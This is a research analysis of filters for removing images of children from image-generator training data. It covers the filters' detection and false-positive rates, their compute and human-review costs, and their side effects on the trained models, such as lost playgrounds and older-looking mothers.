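LLaVA is a much stronger detector than Rekognition on ICCWD and already uses the caption, so there are fewer child images left for a caption detector to find. The table shows the effect of adding a caption detector to LLaVA under the union rule. The last three columns are calculated from rounded published rates, so the numbers of extra child images could be off by one or two.

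| Added to LLaVA with caption, on ICCWD | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Extra child images | Extra false alarms | False alarms per extra child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.8% | 13.0% | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91.6% | 17.6% | 30 | 380 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with reasons | 91.7% | 17.5% | 32 | 370 | 12 |
| 556 terms, whole-word | 91.5% | 18.5% | 28 | 450 | 16 |
| 556 terms, substring | 93.9% | 35.0% | 69 | 1,820 | 26 |

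Random deletion provides a baseline for the last column. LLaVA with the caption leaves about 171 child images and 7,190 harmless images unflagged, so deleting some of these at random would remove about 42 harmless images for every child image. All four caption detectors do better than that, but none comes close to the 1.4 false alarms per child that DeepSeek-V3 added to Rekognition.

DeepSeek-V3 adds so little because LLaVA already finds nearly all the same child images. With reasons, DeepSeek-V3 finds 58.8% of all child images on its own. Both models find 56.9%, so DeepSeek-V3 adds only 1.9%. The two also share some false alarms. LLaVA wrongly flags 13% of all harmless images, but about 24% of the harmless images that DeepSeek-V3 wrongly flags. A misleading caption may cause both models to make the same mistake, or some of the images may show people just over 18.

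DeepSeek-V3 and whole-word matching find almost the same number of extra images of children, and the difference of two to four images is too small to be meaningful. Whole-word matching raises about 70 or 80 more false alarms but takes a tiny fraction of the time.

Substring matching finds more than twice as many extra child images as either of the other two, but most of this advantage appears to be due to chance. Compared with whole-word matching, it adds about 40 child images and 1,360 false alarms, or 34 false alarms per child image. Random deletion at that point would remove 47 harmless images per child image, so deleting 1,360 harmless images this way would also remove about 29 child images.

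Whether an addition is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to miss a child. If missing one is as bad as losing 20 harmless images, adding DeepSeek-V3 or whole-word matching is worthwhile, but adding substring matching is not. About 7% of all CC3M images show a child, compared with 16.9% in ICCWD, so every figure in the last column would be about 2.7 times as high for CC3M if the error rates stayed the same. The true increase is probably smaller, because captions for landscapes and furniture rarely contain words for children.

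### Combined scores on LAION-Face

On the LAION-Face sample, Creţu and colleagues added the caption detectors to Rekognition as well as to LLaVA:

| Image detector | Caption detector added | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Extra child images | Extra false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with caption | None | 85.7% | 3.9% | | |
| LLaVA with caption | DeepSeek-V3 | 89.5% | 8.6% | 9 | 82 |
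| LLaVA with caption | DeepSeek-V3 with reasons | 90.7% | 10.0% | 12 | 107 |
| LLaVA with caption | 556 terms, whole-word | 86.1% | 7.8% | 1 | 68 |
| LLaVA with caption | 556 terms, substring | 87.3% | 18.1% | 4 | 248 |
| Rekognition | None | 86.1% | 7.1% | | |
| Rekognition | DeepSeek-V3 | 91.1% | 12.0% | 12 | 86 |
| Rekognition | DeepSeek-V3 with reasons | 92.4% | 13.3% | 15 | 108 |
| Rekognition | 556 terms, whole-word | 89.0% | 10.9% | 7 | 66 |
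| Rekognition | 556 terms, substring | 89.0% | 20.7% | 7 | 238 |

The extra counts are small and, again, calculated from the published rates. LLaVA with the caption misses only 34 of the 237 child images and Rekognition misses 33, so each result depends on a few images.

Even so, the language model clearly helps. When it gives reasons, it finds 12 of the 34 child images that LLaVA misses (35%) while flagging 6% of the harmless images that LLaVA leaves alone. This is about nine false alarms per extra child image found, compared with 49 if images were deleted at random. Adding it to Rekognition produces about seven false alarms per extra child image and gives the highest detection rate on this test set, 92.4%.

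Adding substring matching to LLaVA shows no clear benefit here. It flags 15% of the harmless images that LLaVA did not flag and finds 4 of the 34 images of children that LLaVA missed, while flagging 15% at random would have found about five. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit, since the true share of missed images that substring matching finds could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 27%. But the result matches the one on ICCWD, where most of the extra hits also looked accidental.

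Whole-word matching finds seven more children when added to Rekognition but only one more when added to LLaVA. Rekognition never receives the caption, so a word like "girl" adds new information. LLaVA does receive it and has probably already taken the word into account. A word list is therefore most useful alongside a detector that works only from the image. Creţu and colleagues did not publish scores for the union of a word list and LLaVA without the caption. Those scores would show how much of the gain comes from using the text at all.

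They also did not combine two image detectors. Rekognition and LLaVA with the caption find almost the same number of children in this sample, but Rekognition relies on faces and LLaVA on the whole scene. If they miss different children, combining them might work better than any pair in the table.

### Why the researchers chose substring matching

For their later experiments, Creţu and colleagues had to filter both datasets in full and train image generators on what was left. For both datasets, they chose substring matching combined with LLaVA given the caption.

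For CC3M, they wanted the highest detection rate, and this combination achieved it among the filters in their main comparison, at 93.9%. That makes sense for an experiment on whether filtering protects a model, because a more lenient filter would have left more images of children in the data, making it easier to blame any failure on the filter. The drawback was a false-positive rate of 35.0% on ICCWD.

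For LAION-Face, the combination of Rekognition and DeepSeek-V3 with reasons had the highest detection rate, but the researchers ruled it out because both are paid online services and labelling the whole dataset would have taken too long and cost too much. Of the filters that didn't need such services, they chose the one with the highest detection rate. It found 87.3% of the child images in the sample, only 1.6 percentage points more than LLaVA with the caption alone, and produced more than four times as many false alarms.

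Someone building a product would have had better options. Creţu and colleagues also tested combinations with the version of LLaVA built on Vicuna, on ICCWD only:

| Added to the Vicuna version with caption | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.6% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with reasons | 92.3% | 14.6% |
| 556 terms, whole-word | 92.1% | 15.6% |
| 556 terms, substring | 94.0% | 32.4% |

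The Vicuna version with whole-word matching needs no paid service. Compared with it, the filter that the researchers chose finds about 30 more child images in ICCWD and wrongly flags about 1,600 more harmless ones, or 53 for each additional child image. Randomly deleting images that the Vicuna version leaves would give the same ratio, so a developer could use that version, delete 23% of the remaining images at random, and end up with about the same two error rates as the chosen filter. Creţu and colleagues write that none of the LLaVA variants performed significantly better than the one they used. This is true of the highest detection rate (94.0% against 93.9%) but not of the false alarms. The Vicuna version takes about twice as long per image.

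### Requiring both detectors to agree

The opposite of the union rule is to flag an image only if both detectors flag it. This can only lower the detection rate and the false-positive rate. The published scores for each detector and for their union are enough to calculate the result:

| Pair | Rule | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rekognition and DeepSeek-V3, ICCWD | Either | 75.3% | 8.2% | 65% |
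| | Both | 34.7% | 0.2% | 97% |
| LLaVA with caption and DeepSeek-V3 with reasons, ICCWD | Either | 91.7% | 17.5% | 52% |
| | Both | 56.9% | 1.4% | 89% |
| Rekognition and DeepSeek-V3 with reasons, LAION-Face | Either | 92.4% | 13.3% | 49% |
| | Both | 61.2% | 0.8% | 91% |

The 97% is approximate, since the 0.2% comes from subtracting rounded figures. It could be anywhere from 95% to 99%.

Requiring both detectors to flag an image produces very few false positives but leaves about 40% to 65% of the child images in the dataset, because the combination can never find more than the weaker detector does. It is therefore unsuitable as the only filter for removing children from training data. It is more reasonable where either signal alone would flag far too many images, as in LAION's cleaning of its own datasets, which required both a suspicious caption and a high score for unsafe content.

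A developer can also remove the images that both detectors flag, keep those that neither flags, and send the rest to a slower but more accurate check. On ICCWD, LLaVA and DeepSeek-V3 disagree on about 1,910 of the 9,937 images, and 580 of these show a child. At that rate, a whole web dataset would leave too many images for people to check, but a larger VLM might be able to check them. With three or more detectors, a developer could instead use the majority rule, which flags an image if more than half of the detectors do. Fanshawe and colleagues describe this rule for medical tests, but Creţu and colleagues report no scores for it.

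An "either" condition can trigger responses other than deletion. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes a classifier for the company's video generator that predicts whether an image depicts someone under 18 or the accompanying text mentions a minor. OpenAI rejected requests to turn an uploaded picture of a minor into a video, but applied stricter limits on sexual, violent and self-harm content to text requests that referred to a minor. In a test on images, the classifier flagged 1,555 of 1,589 realistic children and 36 of 1,370 realistic adults. It flagged only 323 of 1,050 fictional children, since OpenAI wanted to allow harmless drawings. Under the broad definition used for ICCWD, which includes fictional children, its detection rate would be 71%.

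### Filtering captions that a model has rewritten

A caption filter can also run on machine-written captions, which changes what it can add to an image detector. In *Lens* (2026), GPT-4.1 wrote long English captions for about 800 million images, so an English word list would work on all of them, whatever the language of the original page. *Mage-Flow* (2026) collected about 1.3 billion image-caption pairs and used short phrases in the captions to estimate how common different concepts were. It did this to find rare concepts that needed more examples, but the same method could give a quick estimate of how many images show children.

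But a caption that a VLM writes from the image alone adds no information about the image, and a text filter applied to that caption inherits the VLM's mistakes. Any name, date or school that might have corrected them was in the original caption. Flagging an image when either the VLM or a filter on its captions detects a child is therefore likely to find few additional images of children and add some false alarms, as with the repeated stool test. A developer who rewrites captions should keep the originals and filter both versions.

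Checking the new captions against the images only partly solves this. For *LLaDA-Image* (2026), two Qwen models described each image without seeing its original caption, and one of them then removed any captions that mentioned things not in the image. This should prevent some false alarms, such as those caused by a caption that invents a child. It does less for missed children, because a caption that leaves out a boy in the background contains nothing false. The instructions asked for a complete description, which may reduce such omissions, but they also asked for a transcription of any visible text. A word list would therefore flag a photo of an empty shop with a "Kids' Shoes" sign.

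No published test seems to have measured how many images of children a word list or language model can identify from rewritten captions. ICCWD would suit such a test because its labels come from the images and remain valid when the captions change.

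## What each approach costs over a whole dataset

A filter has to check every image or caption in the dataset, so even a fraction of a second or of a cent per image adds up. Creţu and colleagues timed their detectors and recorded what the paid services charged. The table scales their ICCWD figures to two billion images, roughly the size of the English part of LAION-5B, as if each filter processed one image at a time.

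| Filter | Runs on | Seconds per image | Time for two billion | Fees for two billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 terms, whole-word | ordinary processor | 0.00007 | 40 hours | none |
| 556 terms, substring | ordinary processor | 0.0002 | 5 days | none |
| LLaVA | GPU with 17 GB of memory | 0.16 | 10 years | none |
| LLaVA, built on Vicuna | GPU with 21 GB of memory | 0.36 | 23 years | none |
| Amazon Rekognition | paid service | 0.54 | 34 years | $2 million before discounts |
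| DeepSeek-V3, first instruction | paid service | 4.2 | 266 years | $24,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3, second instruction | paid service | 4.3 | 273 years | $10,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with reasons | paid service | 7.3 | 463 years | $86,000 |

Developers would process many images at once. A desktop computer with 16 processor cores could finish the substring matching in about seven hours. A thousand GPUs (the chips on which most AI models run) could finish LLaVA's ten years of processing in under four days, but the developer would still have to pay for ten years of GPU time.

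With a paid service, the processing time depends on how many requests the provider accepts at once. Creţu and colleagues note that DeepSeek slows down heavy users. Kireev and colleagues took between 1 and 13 hours to process 10,000 captions, depending on the time of day and how many requests they sent in parallel. Even at their fastest rate, two billion captions would take 23 years. To finish in 30 days, a developer would need about 3,300 requests running at all times with the second instruction, or about 5,600 if it asked for reasons.

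The second instruction is longer than the first but cost less than half as much. Creţu and colleagues used caching, which stores the unchanging part of each request so that the service doesn't have to process it again. This probably explains the lower price. Asking the model for reasons costs more because providers charge for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces.

DeepSeek has published the model, so a developer can avoid the provider's limits by running it, or a newer open model, on rented hardware. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, from September 2026, puts the cost at $0.12 to $0.35 per million tokens written, if the hardware is never idle. At 100 tokens each, two billion explanations would cost $24,000 to $70,000, roughly 20% to 70% less than the $86,000 DeepSeek would charge. The developer also decides how many captions to process at once.

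### GPU rental for LLaVA

Creţu and colleagues ran LLaVA on all 34.3 million LAION-Face images, which took eight A100 GPUs nine days. That is 1,728 GPU-hours, or 0.18 GPU-seconds per image, close to the 0.17 seconds they measured for LLaVA with the caption. At that rate, two billion images would take about 100,000 GPU-hours.

GPU rental prices vary a lot. The cheapest A100 listed in overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* cost $0.53 an hour on 14 November 2026, after doubling within a week. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that customers were paying $2.74 an hour in mid-October for the H100, the A100's faster successor, while the median advertised price was $3.53.

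At $0.53 an hour, the LAION-Face run would cost about $920, and two billion images about $54,000. At $2.74 an hour, they would cost about $4,700 and $276,000. The true cost is probably in between, because one cheap listing can't supply hundreds of GPUs, and an H100 would need fewer hours than an A100. LLaVA may therefore cost less than DeepSeek-V3 with reasons, or about three times as much. On ICCWD, it finds about 50% more children.

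LLaVA also doesn't need an A100. It uses 17 GB of memory, which fits on some gaming graphics cards. *Cost-efficient Active Learning for Referring Image Segmentation and Grounding* (2026) ran a similar model of the same size on an RTX 3090, at $0.14 an hour. At that price, the card could take almost four times as long per image as the cheapest A100 without costing more.

Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, describes the most accurate methods as computationally intensive. In the study by Creţu and colleagues, running LLaVA on LAION-Face took 72 GPU-days, while training an image generator on the same dataset took 20 (four A100s for five days). They deliberately kept their generators small, though. Stable Diffusion took tens of thousands of GPU-hours to train, but filtering two billion images with LLaVA could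 still take as much computation as training a model of that kind, or more.

### Newer and smaller models

Newer VLMs on newer chips are faster. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports that eight H200 GPUs generated about 90 captions a second, or one every 0.09 seconds per GPU. All 514.6 million captions took about 12,700 GPU-hours. Two billion would take about 49,000, half as many as LLaVA would need at its LAION-Face speed. Some of the gain comes from the H200, which is much more powerful than the A100. A model that only has to answer "yes" or "no" should be faster still, because it generates far less text.

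An image encoder without a language model needs far less computation. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) used a small encoder called DINOv2 to turn each image in LAION-400M into a list of numbers, which took about 24 GPU-hours in total. At that rate, two billion images would take around 120 GPU-hours and cost a few hundred dollars at H100 prices. A developer could then train a simple classifier to recognise children from those numbers and reuse the numbers for other filters.

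Unlike LLaVA, such a classifier needs labelled images for training. Creţu and colleagues did not test one, and it might do well on portraits but badly on small figures in the background. But it would cost less than a hundredth as much as LLaVA, so it seems worth testing on ICCWD before spending $100,000 on a VLM.

### Two published estimates for LAION-Face

Creţu and colleagues estimate that filtering LAION-Face with Rekognition and DeepSeek-V3 with reasons would cost $23,400 and take 11,920 days. Neither number follows directly from the per-image prices and times they list.

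The listed price is $0.001 for Rekognition plus $0.000045 for DeepSeek-V3. Multiplied by 34,325,695 images, that comes to about $35,900, half as much again as the published estimate. Volume discounts explain the difference. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing*, from Amazon's cloud business, explains that the price per image falls as a customer processes more images in a month. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition reduces pricing of all Image APIs by up to 38%* (2021) gives the limits of each price band, in force since November 2021:

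| Images in one month | Price per image | LAION-Face images in this band | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1 million | $0.001 | 1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Next 4 million | $0.0008 | 4,000,000 | $3,200 |
| Next 30 million | $0.0006 | 29,325,695 | $17,595 |
| Above 35 million | $0.00025 | 0 | $0 |

Rekognition would therefore cost $21,795 and DeepSeek-V3 about $1,545, for a total of $23,340. The remaining gap of $60 could come from rounding, since Creţu and colleagues round both the total, to the nearest hundred dollars, and DeepSeek's price per caption.

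The discounts matter even more for larger datasets. If a developer could send two billion images to Rekognition within one month, the discounts would cut the bill from $2 million to about $513,000. That is still roughly two to ten times the cost of renting GPUs for LLaVA, which finds many more of the children in ICCWD.

The estimate of 11,920 days appears to be a mistake. At 7.5 seconds per image, the whole dataset would take 2,980 days, or about eight years. The published number is four times as high and implies 30 seconds per image. The reason for the difference is unclear.

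The two estimates also contradict each other. The $23,400 is correct only if Rekognition processes all the images within one month. Over 11,920 days, it would process fewer than 90,000 images a month, all at the full price, for a total of $35,900.

The corrected estimate of eight years is still far too long for a developer who sends one request at a time, but it makes parallel processing look more feasible. About 330 simultaneous requests would finish the job in nine days, the time LLaVA took on eight GPUs, if both companies allowed that many.

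### Images missed and images wrongly removed

Creţu and colleagues filtered CC3M and LAION-Face by combining substring matching with LLaVA, which was given the caption. This removed 27.2% of CC3M and 26.7% of LAION-Face. They estimate that it left at least 9,800 child images in CC3M and about 519,000 in LAION-Face.

They don't give the number of images that the filter wrongly removed, but it follows from their other figures:

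| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 2,267,817 | 34,325,695 |
| Share that show a child | 7.1% | 11.9% |
| Child images | 161,000 | 4,085,000 |
| Detection rate | 93.9% | 87.3% |
| Child images removed | 151,000 | 3,566,000 |
| Child images left | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| All images removed | 617,000 | 9,165,000 |
| Images wrongly removed | 466,000 | 5,599,000 |
| Share of removed images that show a child | 24% | 39% |

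About three in four of the images the filter removed from CC3M, and about three in five of those it removed from LAION-Face, had no child in them.

These numbers assume that the labelled samples match the full datasets in how common children are and how often the filter finds them. Sampling error matters most for LAION-Face, whose detection rate comes from only 237 child images. That rate has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so the filter could plausibly leave between 350,000 and 690,000 child images in the dataset. For CC3M, the same calculation gives 8,000 to 11,600.

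The CC3M column is also based on the assumption that none of the 1.3 million images where YOLO-11 found no person show a child. If 1% of them do, CC3M contains another 13,000 child images, which would be hard to detect because YOLO-11 has already missed them. If the filter missed them all too, it would have left about 23,000 child images in the dataset instead of 9,800. If it found them at the usual rate, 26% of the removed images would show a child instead of 24%. The assumption therefore has little effect on the precision estimate but a large effect on the estimate of how many child images remain.

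Scaling the ICCWD error rates to two billion images, 7% of which show a child, gives a rough comparison of the filters:

| Filter | Child images missed | Images wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|
| 556 terms, whole-word | 76 million | 125 million |
| 556 terms, substring | 60 million | 459 million |
| DeepSeek-V3, second instruction | 58 million | 115 million |
| Amazon Rekognition | 50 million | 95 million |
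| LLaVA | 17 million | 203 million |
| LLaVA, built on Vicuna | 14 million | 149 million |
| LLaVA with caption, plus 556 terms, substring | 9 million | 651 million |

The figures in the last column are too high, because every image in ICCWD contains a person, and a filter is less likely to mistake a landscape for a child. Across all of CC3M, the filter in the bottom row wrongly removed about 22% of the images without a child, compared with 35% on ICCWD. At 22%, it would wrongly remove about 410 million images from a dataset of two billion.

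### Which detector to run first

Under the union rule, LLaVA doesn't need to check an image that a keyword filter has already flagged, because its answer can't change the result. Let k be the time that keyword matching takes per image, v the time that LLaVA takes, and f the share of images that the keywords flag. If the keywords run first,

average time per image = k + (1 − f) × v

In the LAION-Face sample, substring matching with the longest list flags 17.5% of the images. If the matching runs first, LLaVA only has to check the rest, and the average time per image falls from 0.17 seconds to 0.0002 + 0.825 × 0.17, or about 0.14 seconds. The combined filter still removes exactly the same images. Judging by their GPU time, Creţu and colleagues seem to have run LLaVA on every image. Running the keywords first would have shortened their nine days to about seven and a half. Over two billion images,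 it would save about 17,000 GPU-hours, and the matching would take five days on one ordinary processor.

Keyword matching doesn't need the images, so a developer who starts from a list of web addresses can run it before downloading anything. The developer then never has to copy the flagged images, which saves bandwidth and helps with privacy.

The cheaper detector is not always the one to run first, because an expensive detector that flags many images can spare a cheap one a lot of work. For detectors A and B, which cost a and b per image and flag shares f and g of the images, running A first costs a + (1 − f) × b, and running B first costs b + (1 − g) × a. A should go first if

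a / f < b / g

Keyword matching takes about a thousandth of a second per flag on LAION-Face, while LLaVA with the caption takes more than a second, so keyword matching should run first. For Rekognition and DeepSeek-V3 with reasons, money matters more than time. Rekognition costs about $0.006 per flag and DeepSeek-V3 about $0.0003. Sending Rekognition only the images that DeepSeek-V3 had not flagged would reduce the $23,300 bill by about $2,900.

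If a developer removes only images that both detectors flag, the second detector only has to check the images that the first flagged. With substring matching first, LLaVA would process 17.5% of LAION-Face instead of 82.5%. But the combination would miss most child images, because it could find no more than the 37.6% that the keywords find.

Running a person detector first could save more, without that limit. YOLO-11 found no person in 58% of the CC3M images, so skipping those would cut the number of images LLaVA processes by more than half. Unlike running keywords first, this can change which images are flagged. LLaVA would never process an image of a child in which YOLO-11 found no person, but it could also wrongly flag fewer images without people, such as one of an empty playground.

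### Human review

People can judge an image more carefully than these filters do, but they cost far more. *Learning What Matters* (2025) cites an estimate of 10.3 seconds for a crowd worker to annotate an image with four or five questions and answers. *Cost-efficient Active Learning for Referring Image Segmentation and Grounding* assumes a wage of $8 an hour. If two people label each image, as they did for ICCWD,

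cost per image = 2 × 10.3 × $8 / 3,600 = $0.046

Two billion images would then cost about $92 million. Answering "yes" or "no" should take less time than writing answers, but even at three seconds per person the total would be about $27 million. Wages may also be higher. Creţu and colleagues paid $12 an hour to the people who rated their generated images.

Commercial prices for human review are similar. In an example in AWS's *Amazon Augmented AI*, three crowd workers each receive $0.012 per document page, and AWS charges another $0.02 to $0.03 to manage the review. AWS charges the same fee for images, so reviewing an image would cost about six cents in total. LLaVA costs about a hundredth of a cent per image, even at H100 prices.

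A cheaper option is to let software select the images that people check. *Towards Cost-Efficient Video Dataset Construction with Large Language Models* (2026) used language models to filter videos by their metadata. People then watched the remaining videos, at $8 an hour and three minutes per video. With the best metadata filter, each relevant video cost $0.73. This approach works well for collecting relevant videos if losing a few is acceptable. For removing children from a dataset, the main problem is the images of children that the software misses, and nobody would check those.

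The benefit therefore depends on which images people check. These are rough costs for LAION-Face, after the filter that Creţu and colleagues used and at $0.046 per image:

| Images that people check | Number | Cost | Best possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that the filter removed | 9.2 million | $420,000 | 5.6 million harmless images return to the dataset |
| Only those that the keywords flagged and LLaVA did not | 4.4 million | $200,000 | 4.3 million harmless images return |
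| All that the filter left | 25.2 million | $1,150,000 | 519,000 more child images removed |

Checking the removed images costs about 7 cents for each harmless image restored to the dataset. Finding each missed image of a child costs about $2.20, because only one in 49 of the remaining images shows a child.

Checking only the keyword flags costs $200,000 and returns 4.3 million harmless images to the dataset. A developer could return the same images at no cost by dropping the keywords and relying on LLaVA, but that would leave about 69,000 more child images in the dataset. The $200,000 therefore pays for removing those child images, at about $3 each. The 69,000 is a very rough estimate because it comes from four images in the sample.

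All of these results depend on the assumption that reviewers make no mistakes, which is optimistic because crowd workers often disagree about age. Reviewers may also come across abuse material, so a developer should run hash matching before asking anyone to look at web images.

For a large dataset, people are more useful for measuring how many child images a filter misses than for replacing the filter. Two people could check a random sample of 10,000 images that the filter left in LAION-Face for about $460. If they found children in 2% of them, the developer could estimate the number of remaining child images to within about 70,000, a narrower range than the present 350,000 to 690,000.

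## What missed and wrongly removed images do to the trained model

The filter that Creţu and colleagues chose left many child images in CC3M and LAION-Face and removed millions of harmless images. To find out how both errors affect a model, they trained image generators from scratch on each dataset, with and without filtering. The generators they compared started from the same values and received the training data in the same order, so any difference should come from the filter.

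They trained only the part of the model that produces the picture. They used an existing component to interpret the user's words, as developers usually do. That component had already learned from unfiltered web data what words like "child" mean, so even the models trained on filtered data had some indirect information about children.

### Children wearing glasses as a stand-in

Testing whether such a model can generate CSAM is illegal in the United States and several other jurisdictions, because the law there prohibits even trying, whatever the intent and whether or not it works (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation without Generation*). Creţu and colleagues therefore tested whether their models could produce a child wearing glasses, using glasses as a stand-in for sexual content. Like nudity, glasses can change how a person looks and whether a viewer takes that person for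 a child, but they raise no ethical problem.

The researchers recruited 1,135 adults online to judge the results, showed each of them 12 images, and collected about five ratings per image. The adults rated on a seven-point scale how confident they were that the image showed a child wearing glasses. They also estimated the person's age and noted whether the image looked like a photograph, a doll or a work of art.

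Filtering lowered the raters' confidence by 2.4 points for CC3M and 2.1 points for LAION-Face. But every filtered model could still produce the stand-in with little extra effort. In an interview with Koltermann, Creţu describes doing so as "not hard enough to stop a determined user".

The children also looked older. Their average perceived age rose from about seven and a half with the unfiltered models to about 15 with the filtered ones, and the gap stayed above six years however the researchers worded their requests. One likely reason is that the filter misses more teenagers than toddlers, so most of the children left in the training data are older. The shift may give young children some protection, but the filtered models still generate images of older children.

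When the researchers trained the filtered models further on images of children, the ability came back almost completely and the age gap shrank to about three years. Anyone who can download a model can train it further, so Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering offers limited protection for models a company keeps on its own servers and none for models it releases.

To test whether a perfect filter would do better, the researchers simulated one using a subject that was certainly absent from the model's training data. They chose Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character that first appeared in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. The model could not generate the character when prompted. After further training on pictures of it, 87 of 100 generated images showed the character wearing glasses.

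So perfect filtering might work as long as nobody can retrain the model. I'd be careful with that half of the result, though, because a cartoon cat is easier to keep out than a child.

A model trained without any images of children would still learn from millions of pictures of adults, including 18-year-olds, and might extrapolate from them to someone younger.

### Playgrounds, mothers and women

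Creţu and colleagues found that filtering did almost no damage to image quality by the usual measure. They used CMMD, a score for how far a model's pictures are from real ones on the same subjects (lower is better), and computed it on four sets of test images for each dataset. Only two of the eight comparisons showed a significant change, both for CC3M, where the score worsened by 3% on one test set and 5% on another. These changes are small given that filtering removed more than a quarter of the training images, most of them harmless. This suggests that the false-positive rate is a poor predictor of the model's overall image quality, at least at this scale.

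However, an average over many subjects can hide the loss of a few. The researchers picked three subjects that often appear with children ("playground", "mother" and "woman") and generated 50 images of each with every model. They then repeated the test with models trained on data filtered with DeepSeek-V3 for CC3M and whole-word matching for LAION-Face, instead of substring matching. These filters roughly halved the false-positive rates and slightly lowered the detection rates.

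The table shows the change from the unfiltered model. Figures in parentheses are not statistically significant.

| | CC3M, main filter | CC3M, fewer false positives | LAION-Face, main filter | LAION-Face, fewer false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Playground": confidence that the image shows one, in points | (−0.4) | −0.9 | −2.3 | −1.8 |
| "Mother": confidence that the image shows a woman, in points | +1.0 | +0.8 | (+0.3) | +0.6 |
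| "Mother": age of the oldest person, in years | +12.5 | +13.6 | +8.8 | (+2.9) |
| "Mother": odds of a doll or artwork | (×2.4) | ×3.6 | ×3.7 | ×3.4 |
| "Woman": confidence that the image shows one, in points | (−0.2) | (−0.4) | (−0.2) | (0.0) |
| "Woman": age of the oldest person, in years | (−6.3) | (−4.2) | (+2.8) | (−0.7) |
| "Woman": odds of a doll or artwork | (×0.9) | (×0.9) | ×2.2 | (×0.6) |

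The largest loss is of playgrounds in LAION-Face. Every picture in that dataset contains a face, and the faces in playground pictures are mostly children's, so the filter must have left few of those pictures. CC3M has many pictures without people, presumably including some of empty playgrounds.

In "mother" images, the unfiltered models often showed a mother with a baby. The filtered models produced no babies, as intended, but the women also looked about nine to twelve years older. The filter had removed photographs of mothers with small children, which tend to show younger women. With LAION-Face, the share of "mother" images that a typical rater judged to look like a doll or an artwork also rose, from roughly 22% to 50%.

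The higher confidence for "mother" is less of an improvement than it seems. Raters judged only whether the picture showed a woman of 18 or over, so a woman alone counted as a success, even if the user would have expected a child beside her. Creţu and colleagues also noticed more head coverings in the "mother" images of filtered models, but did not measure this.

### Fewer false positives, different side effects

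On LAION-Face, with the filter that had fewer false positives, generated mothers no longer looked significantly older and generated women no longer looked more like artworks, but playgrounds remained hard to generate.

On CC3M, the change seemed to make things worse, with fewer recognisable playgrounds and more stylised mothers. The result for mothers is weak evidence of a new side effect. The odds of a stylised mother had already risen by a factor of 2.4 with the main filter, just short of significance, and the difference between that and the factor of 3.6 after the change could easily be chance. The drop in recognisable playgrounds is more convincing, and DeepSeek-V3 may have caused it. The word list doesn't include "playground", but a language model used to classify whether a picture probably contains a child could reasonably flag a caption that mentions a playground, even an empty one.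 A filter that makes fewer mistakes overall can therefore still remove more pictures of a particular subject.

With 28 comparisons in the table, one or two would probably look significant by chance alone. The researchers also trained each filtered model only once, so some differences may come from random variation in training.

They also used the models with fewer false positives only to study side effects. So nobody knows whether the main filter gave any additional protection by removing millions more harmless images.

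### Why a perfect filter would still remove playgrounds

Suppose a share c of the pictures of some subject also show a child. A filter with detection rate D and false-positive rate F removes this share of the subject's pictures:

share removed = D × c + F × (1 − c)

A perfect filter has D = 1 and F = 0, so it removes exactly c. The table uses the error rates measured on LAION-Face and two invented values of c, 80% for playgrounds and 10% for women:

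| Filter | Playground pictures removed | Pictures of women removed |
|---|---|---|
| Main filter | 73% | 25% |
| Fewer false positives | 70% | 16% |
| Perfect | 80% | 10% |

Reducing false positives keeps many more pictures of women in the dataset but hardly any more of playgrounds, which fits the LAION-Face results. A perfect filter removes the most playground pictures of the three, because it also removes those that the other two miss. A developer could add pictures of empty playgrounds to make up for the loss, but would first have to know that playgrounds were missing.

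Creţu and colleagues expect models trained on larger datasets to have less trouble drawing playgrounds, since more pictures of them would remain. They do not expect a larger dataset to correct the age of the mothers the models draw. If the filter removes pictures of young mothers more often than pictures of older ones, the remaining pictures will contain too large a share of older mothers, regardless of the dataset's size.

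### From small models to commercial ones

The stand-in differs from abuse images in ways that could make it easier or harder to generate. Children wearing glasses have visible faces and wear clothes, while abuse images may show no face. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not generate both equally well. Their test is probably also too easy for the model, because some of the children the filter missed must have been wearing glasses, so the model could learn the combination directly. A developer who has removed known CSAM leaves far fewer direct examples of abuse in the training data.

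Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, avoided that problem. They trained small generators on portraits of blonde people without glasses and of other people with glasses, and left out every blonde person with glasses. The models could still generate blonde people with glasses. The share of generated images showing this combination rose sharply, from about 0.1% with 750 pictures of people with glasses to about 1.5% with 1,000. In a related test with black hair, however, 64 pictures were enough for a success rate of about 10%, so a developer may not be able to prevent such combinations just by filtering down to a few hundred images.

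Some raters will mistake a 19-year-old for a 17-year-old, so even a model trained on no images of children would probably receive some ratings of "child". Without such a model for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the remaining ability is real. This matters most for the filtered models, whose "children" looked 15 on average.

The other open question is how dataset size affects the protection filtering gives. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to protect large commercial models even less than their own small ones, because more child images remain after a bigger dataset is filtered. They point out that the filtered LAION-Face model produced the stand-in more easily than the filtered CC3M model. But the share of child images that remain is also higher in LAION-Face (about 2.1%, against 0.6% in CC3M), so the comparison can't show whether the number or the share matters.

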